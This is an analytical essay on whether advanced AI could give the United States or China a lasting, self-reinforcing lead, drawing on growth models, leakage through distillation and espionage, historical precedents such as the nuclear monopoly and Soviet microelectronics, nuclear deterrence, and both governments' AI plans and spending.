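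This is what we would expect if AI mainly finds the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches clears them quickly and then has little left to do until someone builds a taller robot. An AI company could likewise get a burst of fast progress that ends long before it has an unassailable lead. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software already running at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

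### What would slow a runaway lead

Ord points out that AI improves itself in steps, not continuously as simple equations assume. Someone has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. Growth can run away towards infinity, as it does in the model above with *p* at 2, only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because designing a better way to train models takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

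Without a runaway, progress could still be extremely fast. Ord describes a plausible course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Generations become as short as they can be, and ability grows at a new and much higher steady rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows.

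If two countries follow this course some months apart, the leader pulls further ahead in the second phase because it speeds up first. Once both are in the third phase, the ratio between them stops changing. In the fourth, the follower catches up as the leader reaches the ceiling. A compounding lead would then be temporary, but it could be very large while it lasted. Ord warns that faster AI research would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

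The feedback might also help only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Developers can easily check whether a program runs faster, so AI could become superb at speeding up programs while improving slowly at tasks with no clear test of success. A country could then have a compounding lead in AI research and mathematics without a similar lead in building aircraft or running a war.

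### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) addresses the same question for whole economies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth greatly.

Normally, countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes, so the American economy would stay about eight times the size of Britain's. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, as it does with *p* at 2, and the larger economy would grow faster. In time, the larger country could produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking any other country.

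Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so a United States with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 percent. To do that, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. They could restrict trade with everyone else, though this would reduce their output somewhat in the short term.

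Forethought finds copying a more convincing objection. During the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology developed elsewhere. To prevent such copying, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling their best AI and machines abroad, although each company would gain from selling. Much of the world's factory space and labour is outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable teaching German workers, for example, to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany.

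Its tentative conclusion is that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. A bloc might do this for ideological or security reasons. In the model, such a policy would mean lowering *m* and accepting slower growth for a while. A government would have to accept that slowdown before anyone could tell whether *p* was high enough to make the policy worthwhile.

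### How knowledge leaks

Rivals learn a good deal from what a leader publishes and sells. Google described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. Arbel and Tokson recall that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A product can reveal almost as much as a paper, and OpenAI's o1 did.

DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1, but copying may take longer than that gap suggests, because DeepSeek may have begun similar work before o1 appeared. Leaders also learn from followers. After R1's release, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. DeepSeek had itself built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's freely available Llama models.

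Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. A developer can do this by sending a rival's model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its models. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the models.

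These figures show a large effort, but not how much the three companies' models improved as a result. Anthropic also has an interest here, because it has called for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Arbel and Tokson mention further signs of copying, such as DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly calling itself ChatGPT and repeating GPT-4's jokes. This evidence is weaker, because a model could pick up the large amount of ChatGPT text on the internet during ordinary training.

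Distillation works only on models that the follower can use. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals nothing to copy, but it would also lose the income from selling it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that income is part of the feedback, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

**Espionage.** Theft could give a rival more than distillation does. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copied it could run the model without repeating the research or training. Arbel and Tokson argue that such files are easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because private companies keep them in data centres connected to networks. Outsiders have breached at least one major AI company and taken private data, and other thefts may have gone unnoticed. Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* think espionage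 could make any advantage short-lived.

A thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft, and still needs chips to run it. If each generation of AI helps to build the next within weeks, the stolen model will soon be out of date unless the thief can steal again or continue the development alone.

Leakage could also fall once AI does the research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Forethought's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that human spies would have nobody to recruit in a company staffed by AI, and that stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. The reader expects that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

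This would lower *m* just when *p* was rising, the combination most favourable to the leader. But the leader would first have to keep its head start through the period when people still did most of the work and could change jobs or sell secrets. The AI would also have to be loyal and secure, because a rival that corrupted it might learn more than any human spy could.

### Leads that lasted

Some technologies have stayed with a few companies or countries for decades. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of making chips. Stealth aircraft, whose shapes and coatings make them hard to detect by radar, have also spread slowly. The American F-117 first flew in 1981, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew in 2011. Both technologies depend on factories and practical skill that rivals cannot easily copy.

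In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Although the Soviet Union had the theory first, it could not turn it into an aircraft before the United States did, so secrecy alone does not explain the American lead in stealth. An idea may therefore leak completely without the ability to use it spreading too.

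AI relies on ideas that spread easily and hardware that does not. The value of the ideas may also depend on the hardware, because new algorithms seem to help most on very large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over three years, these rates give gains of almost 16 times and about 3.4 times. A country that copied every algorithm but could train only small models would therefore benefit much less than one that could train frontier models.

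Chips also limit research. In 2024, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A follower whose AI researchers were as good as the leader's could still test fewer of their ideas if it had fewer chips. This makes compute the part of an American lead most likely to last, and helps explain why governments fight over chip exports. But Arbel and Tokson note that scarcity has also pushed Chinese laboratories to use their chips more efficiently, and they can keep those efficiency gains if they later get more chips.

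Lithography and stealth show that a lead can last, but they are not examples of a lead that helps to extend itself. An AI lead would compound only if it were protected by hardware barriers like those around these technologies and if AI also greatly improved research.

### How large the gap is now

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary because they compare different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Its widely quoted figure put the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, in March 2026. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Claude had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed had 1,464.

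The percentage means very little because in Arena's ratings, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how the models compare. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed by 5 points, the figure was just under 51 percent. On this measure, the American lead was small in March 2026 but larger than a year before, although it fluctuated in between.

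Arena also measures what users like, and users may not notice a difference that would matter to a scientist. Stanford HAI adds that companies may have adapted their models to the site. The ratings also leave out any better models that companies keep private, because users can't try them.

Other organisations estimate how long followers take to catch up:

| Organisation | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
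| Stanford HAI | 39 rating points in March 2026 | Users' votes on the best American and Chinese models |
| Epoch AI | About four months | Open models, which anyone can download, against the best models of any kind |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four to seven months | Performance on cyber tasks |

Epoch's figure is only a rough guide to China's position. Many strong open models are Chinese, but in Stanford HAI's comparison the best Chinese model scored 10 points above the best open one, so China as a whole may be closer to the frontier than open models are. The British figure covers a single field, though one of clear military interest. All three measures show a fairly short lead, but none covers AI's ability to do AI research without human help, the ability that matters most to a compounding lead.

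A lead of a fixed number of months also becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable, but if AI speeds up research so that ability doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable.

The two-country model behaves the same way. Without copying, the follower reaches every level about 0.09 units of time after the leader, whatever the value of *p*. With *p* at 2, the leader goes from being 10 percent ahead to being 11 times as advanced while that delay stays the same. With copying and *m* at 5, the leader's advantage in ability grows from about 1 percent to about 10 percent between time 0.7 and time 0.9, even though the delay more than halves.

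A follower could therefore shorten its delay in months while falling further behind in capability. If China cut its delay from six months to four and AI kept improving at the same pace, the capability gap would narrow. But if the time AI takes to double in capability fell from six months to two over the same period, the leader would go from twice as capable as China to four times as capable.

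## How AI compares with earlier military technologies

Earlier military technologies offer some evidence on how long a lead lasts and what a country can do with one. Britain was first with the dreadnought, a fast battleship whose main guns were all heavy, and the United States was first with powered aircraft and the atomic bomb. Computers are the closest precedent for AI because they helped engineers design better computers, while these earlier inventions did little to help engineers design their successors.

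| Technology | Helps design its successor? | Helps other sciences? | Can rivals count it? | How long the first lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (1903) | Very little | Somewhat | Roughly | About five years, and Europe was ahead by 1914 |
| Dreadnought (1906) | No | Very little | Yes, while still in the shipyard | About three years, until Germany's first |
| Atomic bomb (1945) | No | Somewhat, through reactors and isotopes | Poorly, until satellites could photograph launchers | Four years |
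| Computers and chips (from the 1940s) | Yes | Yes, nearly all | Machines roughly, their uses poorly | About three decades over the Soviet Union, but Japan overtook American makers of memory chips in the 1980s |
| AI | Yes, with people supervising | Yes, but very unevenly so far | Chips roughly, abilities poorly | Months so far |

The dreadnought even cost Britain part of its existing advantage. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else.

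Counting matters because a state that cannot see how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst. Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countries can make informed estimates of each other's computing power. But a company can run its models in another country's data centre, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A rival with an accurate count of chips would therefore still have to guess what the AI could do.

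### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No other country had one until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build one. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The United States learned of the test when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific.

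Spying helped shorten the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers copied it closely. Historians often estimate that this saved them a year or two. They would probably have succeeded by the early 1950s anyway, because Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb worked and Stalin gave the project whatever it needed.

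While the monopoly lasted, the United States had few atomic bombs. Declassified records show nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. A team of dozens needed about two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only around 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but did not expect it to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

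The monopoly also gave Washington little control over what Moscow did. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, but nobody knows how much it mattered.

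For over two decades after 1949, the United States still had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. It tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later. The Soviet Union therefore took about as long to match the American hydrogen bomb as it had taken to match the first atomic bomb.

The American government rejected proposals for a preventive war. A more ruthless government might have used its nuclear lead differently, but it would still have had only a few dozen bombs for most of the period. AI could give a country lasting dominance only if that country turned new knowledge into usable weapons much faster than the United States did after 1945.

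### The Soviet lag in microelectronics

The Soviet Union was not far behind at first. A team led by Sergei Lebedev had a computer working in Kyiv by 1951, and his next machine was among the fastest in Europe. American engineers invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic parts on one chip, in 1958 and 1959. Soviet engineers made their own within a few years, and in 1962 the government chose Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, as its centre for microelectronics.

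The gap then widened. By the 1980s, Western estimates commonly put Soviet chips five to ten years behind American ones. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, an eight-year lag means the leader's chips have 16 times as many.

Better chips helped engineers design the next generation of chips. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers could draw the layout by hand. Intel's 386 chip of 1985 had 275,000, far too many to lay out and check without computers. Computers also controlled the machines that made chips. A country with poor computers therefore found it harder to design and make the chips it needed to build better computers.

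Sales produced a second feedback loop. In the early 1960s, the American armed forces and space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made. By the end of the decade, civilian customers bought most of them, and these sales paid for new factories. Soviet chipmakers worked mainly for the military, so they lacked a comparable source of income and had less practice making chips cheaply and in large numbers.

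Copying Western technology did not close the Soviet Union's gap in computing. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 family of computers, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Soviet agents also bought or stole Western chips and chipmaking machines, despite export controls, but the stolen machines came without spare parts, pure materials or the people who knew how to run them.

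The lag eventually worried Soviet generals. In 1984, more than twenty years after the invention of the integrated circuit, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, warned publicly that new electronically guided conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. Yet the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity with the United States during the same period. Its missiles were generally less accurate than American ones, and it compensated partly with larger warheads.

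This history fits the idea of a compounding lead, but central planning, secrecy and the lack of civilian customers could explain much of the Soviet lag even if leads do not compound. Japan also began behind the United States, and its companies overtook American makers of memory chips in the 1980s. They could buy American technology and sell to the same customers as American companies, which Soviet factories mostly could not. Feedback in chip design did not guarantee that the leader would stay ahead. Today China has large private companies and export markets, as Japan did, but like the Soviet Union it cannot freely buy the best chipmaking machines.

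### AI as an enabling technology

Many scholars compare AI with technologies with even broader uses than the computer chip. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) calls AI an enabling technology, more like the combustion engine or electricity than a missile or a tank. For example, the kind of algorithm that labels holiday photographs can also help the US military search drone video.

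Horowitz argues that if armed forces use much the same AI as businesses, it will spread quickly, and being first will bring little lasting advantage. He thinks the leaders could keep their advantage longer if the most useful military AI comes from specialised defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power. Frontier models have become much more expensive since he wrote, which makes a longer lead more plausible.

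He also argues that inventing a technology matters less than how armed forces use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. A weapon's effect can also depend on whether only one side has it. Machine guns helped attackers whose opponents had none, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped create the trench stalemate of the First World War.

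In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz expected many AI arms races rather than a single one, with many countries developing new algorithms.

Jeffrey Ding, whom critics of the race often cite on technology adoption, disagrees with Horowitz about whether followers catch up. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that a general-purpose technology gives the greatest military advantage to countries that already use it widely in their civilian economies. Computers count as a general-purpose technology, but aircraft and nuclear fission do not, because their military uses are much narrower.

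The benefits of new technologies come slowly. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more from rebuilding so that each machine had its own motor. The first industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Similarly, the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority.

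Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Russia with Britain. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russia had few electrical companies and engineers, and in 1930 it was only just producing as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans could learn Russian marching orders from radio messages, and captured about 100,000 men.

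Russia was poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia kept up better here, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad. This makes it less likely that Russia's electrical weakness came only from poverty or a backward navy. But it is a single comparison, and Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines.

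If Ding is right, training enough engineers to use AI throughout the economy matters more than having the best model. He thinks the United States has an advantage here. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, his work suggests that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply.

### What is new about AI

People who expect AI to give one country a decisive lead argue that comparisons with older technologies such as electricity are misleading, because AI could do research itself, while electricity only powers the laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be more than one new weapon because it could speed up every later military invention. They write that a country with sole control of it might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening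 of the Atomic Screw* likewise distinguishes a single "wonder weapon" from the possibility that superintelligence could speed up science or industry in general.

Earlier technologies shared several features of AI that people treat as new. Computers already help to design better computers, and scientists in nearly every field use them. Electricity also came mainly from civilian industry and changed many parts of warfare at once. Rivals spied on the Manhattan Project, and countries copied each other's published or visible successes long before AI.

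Unlike earlier military technologies, AI can do some of the work of researchers. In 1985, a chip designer used a computer to check a circuit but still had to think of the design. An AI agent can propose a design, write the code, run the test and decide what to try next. A country needs about twenty years to raise and educate a scientist. If AI becomes good enough to replace one, a country could add a researcher by running another copy of the AI on more chips.

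This difference is real but incomplete while people still choose the problems and check the results. It also weakens one part of Ding and Dafoe's argument more than another. AI might help a new technology spread faster by redesigning a factory or teaching soldiers to use new equipment. It would help less against the kind of resistance that kept radio off American ships, because the officers who objected understood what radio could do.

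### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Even a very large research lead might not bring military superiority over a country with nuclear weapons, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways it could. AI might locate every submarine at sea and every mobile missile launcher on land. It might also make possible a defence that stopped all incoming missiles. They say a country that could destroy or block its rivals' weapons would have a "strategic monopoly".

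James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the Perry World House volume that AI is unlikely to give any country the kind of power that nuclear weapons do. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decided the winner. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid more because it cares more about the outcome.

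To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

An attacker that is almost certain to destroy any one weapon may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. Against 200 weapons, the chance of destroying all of them is about 13 percent, and on average two survive. Against 20, the chance is about 82 percent. A country with a small arsenal would therefore have good reason to enlarge it if it thought AI was making its weapons easier to find. The chances might not be independent, because a single method could find every submarine or none of them.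 That would make both complete success and complete failure more likely.

The defender can also respond. Fearon's examples include:

- Using decoys and other forms of deception against an attacker's sensors.
- Keeping missile submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy navies.
- Disconnecting nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.
- Building missiles that can change course unpredictably.
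- Delivering weapons without missiles, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

He thinks such measures would also defeat a missile shield, which its builders could not test against a full-scale attack. Arbel and Tokson add that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to disable with a cyberattack. Fearon expects even a successful cyberattack on a country's nuclear command to have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

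Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not make nuclear deterrence permanently obsolete. His case is weaker against a temporary loss of deterrence, because countermeasures take time and a rival might not know that it needed them. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while, but thinks a planned attack would still be improbable because few leaders would consider the gain worth the risk. He worries more that each side might fear the other's first strike during a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. New missiles and looser safeguards could also create dangers.

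Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a country values. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones let one country overpower others without threatening their nuclear forces. Fearon replies that a nuclear state could answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. He accepts that AI-enabled weapons could decide conflicts with non-nuclear states, or over territory the defender did not consider vital. For instance, better targeting with AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once both sides have AI, he expects it to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers must move across open ground.

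### From research to armed forces

New knowledge has no effect on a battle until someone has turned it into equipment and taught people to use it. Engineers have to build prototypes and test them in realistic conditions, officials have to choose and fund a design, factories have to mass-produce it, and units have to train with it. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Urgency can greatly shorten the process. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb about three years after it began in 1942, but Hendrycks and colleagues put its cost at 0.4 percent of American output, and even then the United States had few bombs for years.

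The delay between discovering a military technology and deploying it gives the follower time to respond. Suppose the leader's AI finds a better way to track submarines a year before the follower's AI would, and the leader then needs six years to test, build and deploy the equipment. If the follower notices the tests, it may have several years to hide its submarines better or build more mobile missiles. The follower needs factories and training too, but some countermeasures are much simpler than the systems they defeat. If the follower builds the same tracking system and also takes six years, the leader has it alone for one year.

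A cyberweapon could go from idea to use much faster than a weapon that has to be built in a factory. Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, assumes that even AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through the largest economies and their armed forces. The two expectations are compatible because a network attack could come years before a new fleet of aircraft.

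AI might also speed up production by designing factories and running the robots in them. Fearon thinks the most important military advantage may go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. That would require companies, officials and armed services to change how they work together, and he doubts that better AI can settle their disagreements over money and authority.

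## Whether the United States and China pursue the same goal

A race for a decisive advantage requires at least two countries that want one. The American and Chinese governments both say they want to lead the world in AI, but leading could mean building the first superintelligence, having the most profitable AI companies, or putting AI into the most factories. A government's spending and its rules on what its companies can buy and sell are better evidence of its goal than its slogans.

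### American money and American aims

Companies do most of the American spending on AI. Private investment in American AI reached $285 billion in 2025, far more than in China, according to New York Times reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Large technology companies also spend heavily on their own data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The planned total had risen to about $725 billion after their first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

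Reaching AGI is part of the stated purpose of the spending. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted something equivalent to AGI within one to two years, and in February Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a near-term thing". Johanna Costigan recalls both statements in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan. But Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also rent computing power to other businesses, and a data centre used to train a frontier model one month can run a bank's customer-service chatbot the next. The $725 billion therefore cannot all be counted as American spending to reach AGI.

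The US government's aim is ambiguous. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which could describe either a monopoly on superintelligence or a very large share of the market. Officials have held both views. Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI, probably while Trump was in office. Trump's adviser David Sacks cared more about how widely the world used American technology.

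Trump's cabinet still uses the language of an arms race. In a clip that Brookings played on its podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to his choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The new name is little evidence of what he expects from AI, since his Energy Department applies it to ordinary research software.

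Washington would have a reason to support the data centre boom even if China had no AI industry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, excluding spending on computers and software.

### What China's plans ask for

China's 2017 national AI plan called for the country's AI industry to catch up with its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, and for China to become the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. The plan was a bid for leadership, and it measured success largely by sales, with targets of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry and 10 trillion for related industries.

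The government gave more detail in August 2025 in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. AI Plus covers six fields, in this order:

1. Science and technology.
2. Industry.
3. Consumption.
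4. People's livelihoods, including jobs, schools and health care.
5. Government and public security.
6. Cooperation with other countries.

In science, the State Council asks for large models built for research, shared scientific datasets and faster progress "from zero to one", meaning from nothing to a major discovery. It also wants AI to help turn laboratory results into products faster, especially in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks. Much of this resembles the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched three months later. Beijing therefore seems to accept the weak version of the case for racing, in which AI speeds up research in many fields. Nothing in the six fields reflects the strong version, in which the leader gets so far ahead that others can never catch up. Neither the targets nor the section on improving models mentions AGI.

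China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy from 2026 to 2030, mentions artificial general intelligence, or something close to it. One sentence, in Euclera's translation, encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and compared its military language about winning the "strategic initiative" to that of the American Action Plan.

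*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the plan's mention of AGI the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a Politburo session in 2023, and describes the wording as deliberately cautious. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, released at the same time, omits AGI, and concludes that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal. The plan also proposes "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" in its section on brain research, which suggests that officials want scientists to try several approaches instead of relying on ever larger language models.

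The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. In a LessWrong discussion, *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one reader argues for the second translation and notes that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set the country's top priorities and influence which officials are promoted. Both points seem right. The phrase is old and ambiguous, but its inclusion in a five-year plan gives it more authority.

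The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes much further. It cites a reference to general AI in the 2017 plan and argues that Beijing is combining AGI and adoption in a single strategy. The two fit together, since a more general model is useful in more workplaces, but a few words in a long list are weak evidence that AGI is *central*. The same five-year plan also covers nuclear fusion, a deep-sea base and asteroid defence.

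Beijing also has political reasons to prefer adoption. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. The Communist Party would find it hard to steer an AI system more capable than the people supervising it.

### State money and scattered computers

China's government supports AI on a large scale, though a smaller one than in the United States. According to enikos.gr, state-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year, though probably far more in the later years than in the early ones. In 2025, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more. A $138 billion national venture capital fund is planned to last 20 years and must also cover robotics and other advanced industries.

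Chinese companies are also poorer than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four large American companies plan to spend an average of about $180 billion in 2026, ten times as much. R. David Edelman told Brookings that the free cash flow of a few American companies probably exceeds what the Communist Party can mobilise for AI.

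These totals understate Chinese support, because much of it takes the form of cheap inputs. One technology park outside Beijing gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that energy subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. He adds that the state makes the choices it prefers cheaper rather than telling companies which models to build.

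China's five-year plan restores central control over where new data centres go, and calls for a national network to send work to data centres with spare capacity. According to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and many stood underused. The plan is meant to make better use of computing power across the country, whereas a government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably gather its best chips in one place.

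Such a network works well for many ordinary tasks but is much less useful for training a frontier model, which needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly and therefore usually sit close together. The plan includes "feasibility studies" for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which would suit such training, but these studies are an early step. For now, China's computing power, like that of the United States, remains divided among competing companies.

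### Chinese companies that want AGI

Some Chinese companies openly pursue the goal that the government barely mentions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, when he called AGI certain and only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. His roadmap had three stages:

1. AI learns from human knowledge and begins to reason.
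2. AI uses tools and acts on people's behalf.
3. AI connects to data from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people.

He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, and said the company would spend more than its existing three-year budget. Alibaba rents out computing power, so like its American competitors it gains when customers believe that demand will soar. Still, the third stage is recursive self-improvement, and the strong version of the case for racing depends on that feedback.

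Others have since taken up the idea. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 21 November 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is one of the world's strongest open models. A company that cared only about factory software would have little reason to build it, although a capable general model also helps with adoption.

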